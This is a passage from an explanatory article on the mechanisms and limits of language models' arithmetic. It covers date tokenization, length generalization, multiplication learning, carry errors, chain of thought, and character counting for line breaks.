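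These failures involve familiar years, and the comparison itself works as usual. The model fails because it doesn't identify which kind of comparison the sentence requires. Hanna and colleagues note that the circuit might be a lookup table that stores which years come after each starting year. They found the years represented in order inside the model, which could support a more general method, but removing that structure did little damage to performance. They concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

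### How tokenizers split dates

Hanna and colleagues had to leave out years like 1700, because GPT-2 has a single token for 1700 but splits 1732 into 17 and 32. Full dates cause more trouble. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, compared how different tokenizers split 10271606, which stands for 27 October 1606 in the American order:

| Tokenizer | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Ideal split | 10, 27, 1606 |
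| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 |
| GPT-3 | 1027, 16, 06 |
| Llama 3 and GPT-4o | 102, 716, 06 |
| Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek | one piece for each digit |

In the Llama 3 version, the token 716 contains the last digit of the day and the first two digits of the year. Before the model can calculate with this date, it has to separate the day digit from the year digits and join each to the rest of its number.

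Bhatia and colleagues measure such damage with a score that rises when a tokenizer breaks up the day, month or year, loses separators, adds tokens, or produces tokens that differ from the ideal ones. Llama 3's split scores 0.40, while splitting the date into single digits scores 0.55. That ranking is debatable, because splitting into single digits uses more tokens but never mixes a day with a year, and it treats every date the same way.

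Accuracy also depends on how dates are written. A Llama 3 model got 53% of questions right when dates had the form 2025/03/14, but only 35% when they had the form 20250314. The dates were the same, so the model can't have been looking them up in a form independent of how they were written.

Models recover at least some of the date in later layers. The researchers trained probes to detect whether two differently written dates were the same. For dates from 1600 to 2010, the probe passed 80% accuracy at layer 12, halfway through the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and at layer 4 of the 7-billion-parameter version. The results were the same for dates from 2025 to 2599, which suggests that the comparison doesn't depend on the model having seen the dates before. The test is easy, however, because two dates drawn at random from several centuries nearly always have different years, so the probe can succeed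 without a full representation of either date.

### Historical and future dates

Questions that require calculation or knowledge are harder. Bhatia and colleagues also asked models to answer questions about events on given dates and to do sums such as finding the date 10,000 days before another. Date sums need the irregular lengths of the months as well as addition, and *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives models a date calculator for them. Without one, all the models in the 2025 study did best on dates from 2010 to 2025 and worst on dates after that. Four of them scored as follows:

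| Model | Before 2000 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2025 | After 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 68% | 71% | 58% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 62% | 74% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59% | 65% | 67% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 49% | 50% | 43% |

This looks like a mechanism that works best within its trained range, but tokenization could produce the same pattern. Tokenizers usually give common strings their own tokens, so a rare date tends to be both less familiar to the model and split into more tokens. OLMo's tokenizer splits future dates much more badly than recent ones, and OLMo also had the largest drop in accuracy. But Qwen splits every four-digit year into four digits, and its accuracy still fell from 67% to 56%, so something other than the number of tokens must explain its drop. Missing knowledge may explain part of the pattern for older dates, since a model can understand "1990" without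 knowing which team a footballer played for that year.

In a larger study, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of splitting depends on the language. They translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote the dates in several formats, including the Islamic and Chinese lunar calendars. Models had to answer the resulting 15,000 questions without writing out any steps. Most did much worse in Hausa, a language with little text online. Llama 3.1 8B got 67% right in English and 41% in Hausa, and Qwen 3 4B got 55% and 9%.

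In Hausa, models whose tokenizers split dates more badly also did much worse at date arithmetic, with a correlation of −0.97, compared with only −0.17 in English. Gemma 3 keeps the English word "October" whole but breaks the Hausa "Oktoba" into three pieces, so a date in Hausa can have its month split as well as its year. In English and Chinese, a better predictor of accuracy was how closely a model's internal representations of dates, especially years, followed a straight line.

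These are correlations, and Bhatia and colleagues did not test whether altering the line changed the answers. Arabic and Hausa were also the only two languages in the group with less training text. Still, the English results suggest that a model can learn to reassemble the pieces of a date if it has seen enough dates split the same way. A new calendar or an unfamiliar month name can therefore cause errors even when the numbers in the calculation are small.

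## What happens when the numbers are longer than those in training?

Most of the sums discussed so far had answers of three digits or fewer. Longer numbers are a stricter test because training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so a model that adds them reliably must be doing more than recalling stored sums.

Early results suggested that models depended heavily on familiar numbers. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-style models on arithmetic and unit conversion and counted how often the terms in each question appeared in the models' training text. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the rarest tenth. A lookup table would produce this pattern, but so would a sound procedure if training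 had given the model poor vectors for rare numbers.

*Faith and Fate* (2023) then drew attention to multiplication. GPT-3 did poorly at it even after further training on the task, and GPT-4 did poorly even when it wrote out its steps. Both models are now several generations old.

### Training on short sums and testing on longer ones

Outsiders rarely know which sums were in a commercial model's training data, so the clearest tests come from small models that researchers train from scratch. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Column addition needs a rule for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry, or 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 rules. The training sums use all 200, so a model that had learned column addition would already have every rule it needed for three-digit sums.

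The standard version averaged 92% accuracy over five runs. Shintani then added a leading zero to each number, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056, and accuracy fell to 0.08%. The model had trained on these same sums, and only the positions of the digits in the line had changed, so it must have tied its rules to those positions.

Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44%, but the model still got almost no real three-digit sums right. When both numbers are below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 if it doesn't, and the model treated it that way in three-digit sums too. In sums like 241 + 320, where nothing carries into the hundreds, it favoured 0 over the correct digit, 5. This is a form of saturation, since the output stays at values that training covered. Extra examples designed to correct this made the model favour the right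 hundreds digit, but it then often got the lower digits wrong. The model has one layer and vectors of only 16 numbers, so it is far smaller than any commercial one, but its failure shows that covering every digit rule in training isn't enough to make a model add longer numbers correctly.

Longer numbers are difficult partly because the model has to line up the digits in columns. A transformer usually tracks each token's position in the text or its distance from other tokens. Neither directly identifies which digits belong in the same column, and the positions of matching digits change with the length of the numbers. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, found a combination of data format and position code that let standard transformers add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training. But the result depended on the random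 starting weights and the order of the training data. Some runs were nearly perfect at 100 digits, while others scored 0% at 90.

Two groups then tied each digit's position code to its place value. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) gave digits in the same column the same position number. In 653 + 049, for example, 6 and 0 might both get position 6, 5 and 4 position 7, and 3 and 9 position 8, with matching numbers for the digits of the answer. The model also wrote the answer backwards, starting with the units digit, so that it could work out each carry before needing it. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used a similar code called Abacus embeddings.

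| Position code | Longest numbers in training | Longer numbers in the test | Accuracy on the longer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position coupling | 10 digits | 70 digits | above 95% |
| Position coupling | 20 digits | 135 digits | above 95% |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits (the longest tested) | above 95% |
| Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | 100 digits | up to 99% |

The results with position coupling needed only one layer, and six-layer models did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that larger models more easily learn shortcuts that work only for the trained lengths.

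Both groups started the numbering at a random point for each training example. A twenty-digit sum might use positions 1 to 20 one time and 71 to 90 the next, so short sums also train the position codes that longer sums will need. These models apply the same digit rules in many places, which a table of whole sums could not do. But as McLeish and colleagues acknowledge, the model still can't go beyond the positions used in training, which the researchers choose.

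Unfamiliar positions don't explain every failure. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) trained transformers to track the state of simple machines, randomly shifting the positions so that training covered every position in the test. The models did better on longer sequences but still made errors. Models also extend to longer sequences much more easily on some tasks than on others. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), models trained to count on sequences of up to 60 tokens were still nearly perfect at 150.

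A standard transformer can also extend its own range in small steps. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model answers problems slightly harder than those it has trained on, the researchers filter the answers by length and majority vote, and the model trains on those that remain. Repeating this allows the model to reach very long problems, although wrong answers that pass the filter can set off what the paper calls an "error avalanche". Other kinds of network can make a large jump instead. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), networks trained on short records of single steps added 5,000-digit numbers.

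### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Transformers can fail at multiplication even when the test numbers are no longer than those in training. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with the units digit written first. It got less than 1% of new four-digit problems right. A model with six times as many layers did no better.

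In one of their examples, 8331 × 5015, the model has to combine several single-digit products with the carry from the previous column to get each digit of the answer.

| Column of the answer | Products of digits | Total with carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tens | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 18 + 1 = 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Thousands | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 48 + 1 = 49 | 9 | 4 |
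| Ten thousands | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 23 + 4 = 27 | 7 | 2 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×0 + 3×5 | 15 + 2 = 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 40 + 1 = 41 | 1 | 4 |
| Ten millions | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 41,779,965. Its thousands digit depends on every digit of both numbers, because four products of digits contribute to it directly and six more contribute through the carry.

The model first learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, which depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers. It then learned the hundreds, but never the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit. When the researchers changed single digits in the problem, the model's scores for these middle digits didn't change as they should have, so it wasn't using all the digits it needed. The middle digits are probably hard to learn gradually, because leaving out one product of four can change the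 resulting digit to almost any value, so learning only three of the four does little to improve the model's predictions.

The researchers then trained an identical network with a different method, called implicit chain of thought. At first, each training example included the working, with partial products and running totals. They removed eight tokens of this working at each stage until only the problem and the answer were left. This network reached 100% accuracy without writing out any steps.

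Its attention heads had learned to store intermediate results and collect them later. In the first layer, each head attended to one digit from each number and stored the pair at the current position. For the hundreds digit in the example, the pair (3, 5) was stored at the position of the second number's units digit, and the pairs (3, 1) and (1, 0) at the position of its hundreds digit. Heads in the second layer then gathered the pairs from those positions. A probe could read the column total, 19 in this case, much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed.

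To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues returned to ordinary training but added one task, predicting each column's total. The two-layer model then reached 99% without seeing written steps. Two layers were therefore enough at this size once training directed the model towards the right intermediate quantity. Ordinary training does not always fail so badly, and Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

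*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the digits are far apart only because text puts them in a single line. If the products are laid out in a grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. That seems right about multiplication, but a language model receives the line of text and has to build any such grid itself. The network that succeeded had built something like a grid for four-digit numbers, but its attention pattern was tied to particular positions, so it would probably fail on five-digit numbers.

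### What kinds of mistakes do large models make?

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models to add random numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Without a tool for running code, all of them got much worse as the numbers grew, and most already made noticeable errors at 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's.

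One kind of error is misalignment, where the model adds the digits in the wrong columns. For 555555 + 123456, putting a zero at the end of the first number gives an answer that begins 567900 instead of 679011. Tokenization seems to contribute. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned a number, they most often shifted it by three places, the length of a full token. But single-digit tokens don't solve the problem, since models that use them made more misalignment errors overall.

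The other kind involves close calls in carrying. The model carries a one when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied such errors in Qwen3-4B, which they gave three ten-digit numbers at a time. They propose that the model estimates the carry into each column as a continuous quantity,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

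where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the hundreds digit of 45 + 54, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so there is no carry. For 46 + 54, it is 0.9 + 0.10 = 1.00, so there is one. A little noise in the estimate could confuse these two cases, but would do no harm to 12 + 13, where Φ is 0.25. Qwen3-4B's errors did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number.

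An imperfect version of column addition would also make mistakes at single carries, but there would be no particular reason to expect more errors at a total of 9 than at a total of 4, since both are entries in its digit table. The errors look more like those of a rough estimate, similar to the one that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to handle the carry in 36 + 59. Writing the answer from the left may add to the errors, because the model has to account for each carry before it reaches the columns that produce it.

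The number of carries in a sum does not reliably predict its difficulty. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model correctly answered at least 97% of sums with long chains of carries, but only 66% to 74% of those the paper calls carry distractors.

Bie and colleagues found that the close-call errors in long sums were roughly independent of one another. If a model gets each close call wrong with probability *p*, it should get a sum with *n* close calls right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About one column in five is a close call, so a sum of two 100-digit numbers would have about 20. With *p* at 1%, the model would get that sum right 82% of the time. Accuracy can decline smoothly with length even when the model is estimating its carries, so a smooth decline is weak evidence for column addition.

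Errors in multiplication follow a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small open models 16,991 problems to answer without writing out any steps. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right overall, but only 26.5% when both numbers had three digits. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. It's as if the model had kept the wave of period 2 but lost the information needed to choose among the five odd or five even digits. Both the wave account and the bag-of-heuristics account predict errors like these.

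The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in similar models from Meta and Google. Bolton and colleagues also tried to fit Wen and colleagues' account of carrying to these errors, but it did worse than assuming a constant error rate. A good explanation of addition errors may therefore not apply to multiplication, or even to the same operation in another model. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak found that models could read the numbers accurately from text, images or audio and still fail to multiply them, so misreading is not the main cause.

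### Writing out the steps

Even strong models soon reach a limit when they can't write out their steps. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models answer immediately after ten solved examples in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right, but almost none of the problems with five to seven nested operations. A chain of thought raises that limit by letting the model write intermediate results in its output and use them in later steps.

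Suppose the model adds two forty-digit numbers by writing out each column. The whole sum is almost certainly new to it, but each column is one of the same 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. After writing a column's digit and carry, the model can read them back as input for the next column. Each new token also takes another pass through all the layers, so the model can do far more steps in sequence than its layers would allow in a single pass.

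Longer numbers still make the problem harder, because the model has to find the right digits in a longer text and has more chances to make a mistake. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers by hand, for example, takes 81 single-digit products.

A single wrong step can make the final answer wrong. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79. It correctly found the partial products 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. The method was right and the numbers were short, so the mistake was not caused by going beyond the trained range.

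Whether written steps work for chains longer than those in training depends on how easily the model can find the tokens it needs for the next step. The transformers in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* failed on longer sequences when they had to answer directly. When they wrote down intermediate states and had a built-in preference for recent tokens, they learned a step-by-step solution that extended to longer sequences. The preference probably helped because each step needed only the latest state and the next input. Column addition is harder to extend this way because the next pair of digits may be far back in the text.

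*Numeracy in Large Language Models* found a similar benefit in a commercial model, Gemini 3, which it tested at two levels of thinking on 44 combinations of numerical task and format. With minimal thinking, the model's accuracy fell from 92.5% on the shorter inputs to 63.4% on the longer ones. With extended thinking, it scored 86.4% and 85.0%, nearly closing the gap. Extended thinking used about 21 times as many tokens, and the extra steps introduced some errors on problems that the model could otherwise answer directly. The boundary between short and long inputs was set for the benchmark, so it may not match the range of lengths in Gemini's training data.

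Tests in an unfamiliar number system show how much the steps depend on practised facts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on problems with numbers of one to ten digits in base 10 and base 7. The written methods are the same in both bases, but the digit tables differ, so 5 × 5 is 25 in base 10 and 34 in base 7. Each model had 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once, but an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved. For one DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the unsolved share rose from 6% at three digits to 74% at four.

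All of those numbers were short compared with the ones in the addition studies, so length alone can't explain the failures. A likely reason is that the models have learned the general method but have had little training on the base-7 table, which a long multiplication uses many times. The scoring is also lenient, because a problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 answers is right.

More attempts help only if something can identify the right answer. Liu and colleagues calculate how accurate the check must be when a model checks each step in a chain and repeats those that fail. To guarantee that a chain of 100 steps succeeds 95% of the time, fewer than about 0.05% of the steps that pass the check may be wrong. Retrying a step makes it more likely that some answer will pass, but doesn't make the check more accurate.

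The newest models can nevertheless carry out fairly long calculations. An informal test called *LLM Mental Math* (2025), updated in June 2026, asked models to do seven multiplications five times each, up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. No model had solved the hardest problem in May 2025, but the test's answer to it was wrong at the time because JavaScript had rounded it, so the improvement on that problem may be smaller than it looks. Some models could also have remembered the answer, since the test has only one problem of each size and the hardest is a well-known product.

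### Calculators and code

A model that can run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. In Bie and colleagues' addition tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers grew. It usually wrote a short Python program. Python has a general addition algorithm that works for whole numbers of any length that fits in memory, so the model only has to call Python and copy the numbers in and out.

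The model still sometimes failed to call the tool or copied the tool's answer incorrectly. To copy a hundred digits, it has to keep its place in a long string, and it also loses its place when it adds digits in the wrong columns.

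## How do language models keep track of position in a text?

A model has to keep track of its position in the text to line up columns of digits or copy a long number. That position is a number, and it can exceed the range seen in training. For most purposes the model counts in tokens, but some tasks require a count of characters, which the tokens don't show.

Breaking lines is one such task. In many emails, code files and court rulings, each line ends before it exceeds a fixed width, so a model trained on them has to predict the newline character that ends each line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

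In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines hold at most 50 characters. The third line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. To get both cases right, the model has to count the characters in the line, estimate the line width from earlier lines, work out how much room remains, and compare that with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

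### Counting the characters

The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. At every width, Claude predicted the newlines with high probability by the third line.

Each token's vector already contains information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first layer combine these lengths into a rough count. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends to the previous newline. After that, it spreads its attention over a limited stretch of recent tokens. Its output is roughly the number of tokens times four, a typical token length, corrected if the recent tokens were unusually long or short.

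Suppose a head attends to the newline for the first 4 tokens of a line and can then look back over 8, with each token counted as 4 characters. Near the start of the line, it contributes an estimate of 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once the newline is out of reach, it contributes about 12 × 4 = 48, however long the line gets. Heads with different reaches cover different parts of the line. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

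Among 10 million learned features, the researchers found ten whose activity rises and falls smoothly with the character count. Two of them were active on "called" in the aluminum example, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. The word ends at character 42, below the second range, so the ranges evidently have soft edges. At most counts, two features are active. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the features track position less precisely towards the end of a long line. Together the ten features tile the range of counts, and dictionaries of other sizes produced features with very similar ranges.

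The researchers also averaged the residual stream in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six directions account for 95% of the variation among them. The ten features sit at intervals along this curve, and mixing the two or three active ones approximates the points between them well. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing.

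Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to survive noise. A curve can space out 150 counts this way while keeping their vectors about the same length. On a straight line, the vectors for high counts would have to be very large, and normalisation would then squeeze them together.

Two experiments showed that Claude uses this code. Removing the six directions in an early layer greatly increased Claude's prediction error when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum example, the researchers replaced the average activity for 42 characters with the average for other counts, changing only the six directions at the last two tokens in three early layers. This was enough to change whether Claude started a new line.

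### Comparing the count with the width

Each newline token has similar features for the length of the line it ends. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

Attention heads then compare the width with the count. A head scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the current token and one from the earlier token. In what the researchers call boundary heads, the weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A count of 42 might line up with a width of 50. So the head attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full.

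A single boundary head's output can be similar with 5 characters remaining in the line and with 17. Claude has several boundary heads in the same layer, usually about three, each with a different offset, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances near the end of the line.

The rotation is a rule rather than a lookup table, which would need 22,500 entries to cover all pairs of counts and widths up to 150. The rule works for every width in the tests, but like adding with waves, it works only within the range covered by the codes it uses.

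In late layers, the room remaining on the line and the length of the likely next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The researchers calculated such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. It ranked a place where a newline came next above one where it didn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because Claude predicts the wrong next word.

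### A miscount on a line of ordinary length

Some of the counting heads also respond to the string "@@", which programming tools print in lists of changes to a file. In these lists, it can make sense to count characters from the "@@" instead of from the newline.

Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. Heads that had attended from one newline to the previous one now also attended to the @@, and the probability of a newline fell substantially from its original 79%. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction much more came mostly from code, such as ">>" and "||". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to be more disruptive.

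The researchers call this a visual illusion. The count and the width were both well within the range Claude normally handles, so a gap in the tiling can't explain the error. The heads used a starting point that suits a different kind of document. GPT-2 made a similar mistake when it applied its comparison of years to a sentence that required an earlier date.

### Do open models count in the same way?

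In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky of the company T-Tech repeated much of the analysis. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters per line, measured how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged, and trained a linear probe on each layer to read the character count.

| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer for the probe | R² of the probe | Variation in the top three directions |
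|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

A probe can read the count from a model that still predicts line breaks poorly. The probe worked slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, yet the smaller model predicted far fewer newlines. Size doesn't fully explain performance either, since the largest GPT-2 is nearly four times the size of Pythia-410m but predicted only 19.7% of newlines. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the models were trained on different amounts of text with fixed line widths.

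These results differ from Anthropic's in two ways. The count was clearest in layers 3 to 18 of the open models, whereas in Claude it was clearest in the first two layers. Three directions captured most of the curve in the open models, compared with six in Claude. The test text may explain part of the second difference, because Sinii and Balagansky used a single width and Anthropic mixed many.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model uses its character count by removing the three main directions in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. On 150-character lines, this raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions made no difference.

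A larger Llama model uses much the same mechanism to count other things. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studies Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". Three attention heads in layer 18 produce a combined output that grows as the sentence approaches its required length. Each head responds most strongly at a different stage, and the code for position lines up with the code for the target length, as in Claude.

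The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues showed the model two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, and had it predict where a third would end. When they copied in activity from the ends of shorter strings, the model usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The heads also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.

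Precision fell as the target length grew. For targets below 11 words, almost all the sentences had exactly the right length. At 24 words, the median error was still under four words. Detectors whose ranges widen with the count would produce this kind of gradual decline, while a table with missing entries would fail more abruptly.

Language models encode some ordered quantities less neatly. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. The representations of bracket depth and table columns each varied mostly along one direction. In the Gemma models, a set of features together covered the range of bracket depths, with each feature responding to part of it. Indentation took two or three directions, and the size of numbers took four or five and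 showed no clear order.

Even the result for brackets is weaker than it looks. In Gemma-2-2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the code mainly separated being inside brackets from being outside them. The probes got at least 99% of their training examples right but only 53% to 57% of new ones. Bassi and Tomar propose that neat codes appear when the token itself determines the value. That doesn't fit character counting, because Claude has to add up the characters from all the tokens in the line.

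### How the counting curve forms

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, 2026) followed the curve for character counts as it formed in a small transformer that learned to break lines of one fixed width. The model began to place line breaks accurately fairly suddenly, at the same time as the curve appeared.

At different points in training, Chaudhari also removed the directions that would later hold the count. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, the same removal did increasing damage, so the model came to depend on the code as the code formed. Starting from smaller random weights delayed the transition. Chaudhari used only one line width, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model would learn to compare different widths as Claude does.

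### Lines longer than 150 characters

Anthropic tested lines of 15 to 150 characters, so its study gives little evidence about longer ones. Todd and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on line widths up to 300 characters. The model broke lines 13.5 characters too early on average, and its errors were larger at greater widths and when it had seen fewer earlier lines.

The curve also changes beyond 150 characters. A helix accounted for 69% of the variation in the three directions the researchers measured for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. The curve makes one turn in about 155 characters but doesn't make a second. This is evidence against aliasing, since a code that repeated every 155 characters would represent 200 and 45 the same way.

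Saturation is more plausible. If the model represents counts of 170 and 290 in nearly the same way, it will treat a 300-character line as almost full at 170 and break it much too soon. Llama did make some breaks 40 to 100 characters early. But the test could only record early breaks, because each line ended at its correct width. The researchers also did not check whether the model represents high counts the same way.

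The effect of further training complicates this explanation. Todd and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on lines of up to 150 characters, then retested the model on widths up to 300. The average error fell from 13.5 to 4.6 characters, with some of the largest gains at long widths. If Llama had lacked entries for 151 to 300, training on shorter lines could not have supplied them. The original training text surely included some long lines, so the extra training may have strengthened an existing longer-range code.

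### When the text is longer than any in training

A model has to compute a character count itself, but its architecture supplies a code for each token's position. Older models store these codes in a learned table. GPT-2's table has 1,024 vectors, one for each position in its input, and the model adds the matching vector to each token's vector. Gurnee and colleagues note that these vectors form a rippled spiral, so neighbouring positions have similar codes. The table has no entry for position 1,025, so GPT-2 can't process an input longer than 1,024 tokens unless someone adds rows and trains them.

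Neurons can divide token positions into ranges too. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied Meta's OPT models, which also have a learned position table. They found neurons whose firing depended mostly or entirely on position. In the smaller models, sets of these neurons marked out ranges of positions, much as Claude's features mark out ranges of characters. The larger models encoded position less explicitly.

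Most current models use rotary position codes instead, which replace the table with a formula. Each attention head splits its vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. When the head compares tokens at positions *m* and *n*, only the difference between their angles matters. For pair *i*, counting from zero, this is

(*m* − *n*) × b^(−2*i*/*d*) radians,

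where *d* is the length of the vector and b is a constant, originally 10,000. If *d* is 128, the fastest pair makes a full turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000.

The formula gives an angle for any distance, but training covers only some of these angles. In a model trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair never turned more than about 27 degrees during training, but it turns about 54 degrees across 8,192 tokens. Of the 64 pairs, 18 don't complete a full turn in 4,096 tokens, so these reach angles in longer texts that didn't occur in training. The faster pairs only repeat angles that were common in training.

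A model can fail beyond its trained length even if its position code follows a general rule. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*, showed that attention scores can become extremely large there and ruin the model's predictions. They fixed this by compressing the positions. For example, to use a model trained on 4,096 tokens with a text of 8,192, you halve every position, so token 8,000 gets the code for position 4,000. With this change and up to 1,000 steps of further training, they extended Llama models from 2,048 tokens to 32,768.

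This method brings the new positions back into the familiar range, but does not teach the model to handle larger angles. It also halves the angle between neighbouring tokens, which makes them harder to tell apart. A later method, YaRN, reduces this problem by mainly slowing the pairs that already turn slowly. Developers can also raise b and train on longer texts. Llama 3 sets b to 500,000, so its slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete a turn.

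### Long-context models in 2026

In 2024, Google offered a version of Gemini that could take in a million tokens. But a model that accepts a long text doesn't necessarily keep exact track of what is in it.

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan tested how well more than 100 model versions could count identical symbols, such as a row of a's separated by commas. The models counted accurately up to some limit and then abruptly lost count, often answering with a round number like 500 or 1,000. The limits were far below the advertised input lengths, though newer models often had higher limits. Versions that reasoned before answering often used several times as many tokens but gained little.

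Dai and Fan concluded that current models can't reliably follow even simple rules, which is a lot to infer from one kind of task. The revised version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), sets the limit of a model's counting ability at the length where exact answers are no longer the majority. Without that condition, a drop from perfect accuracy to 95% could have been treated as the limit.

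These failures occur well within the trained length, so unfamiliar position codes can't explain them. Gemma 3 27B made its first mistake at 27 items. The count followed a straight line in the model's activations up to that point, but not beyond it.

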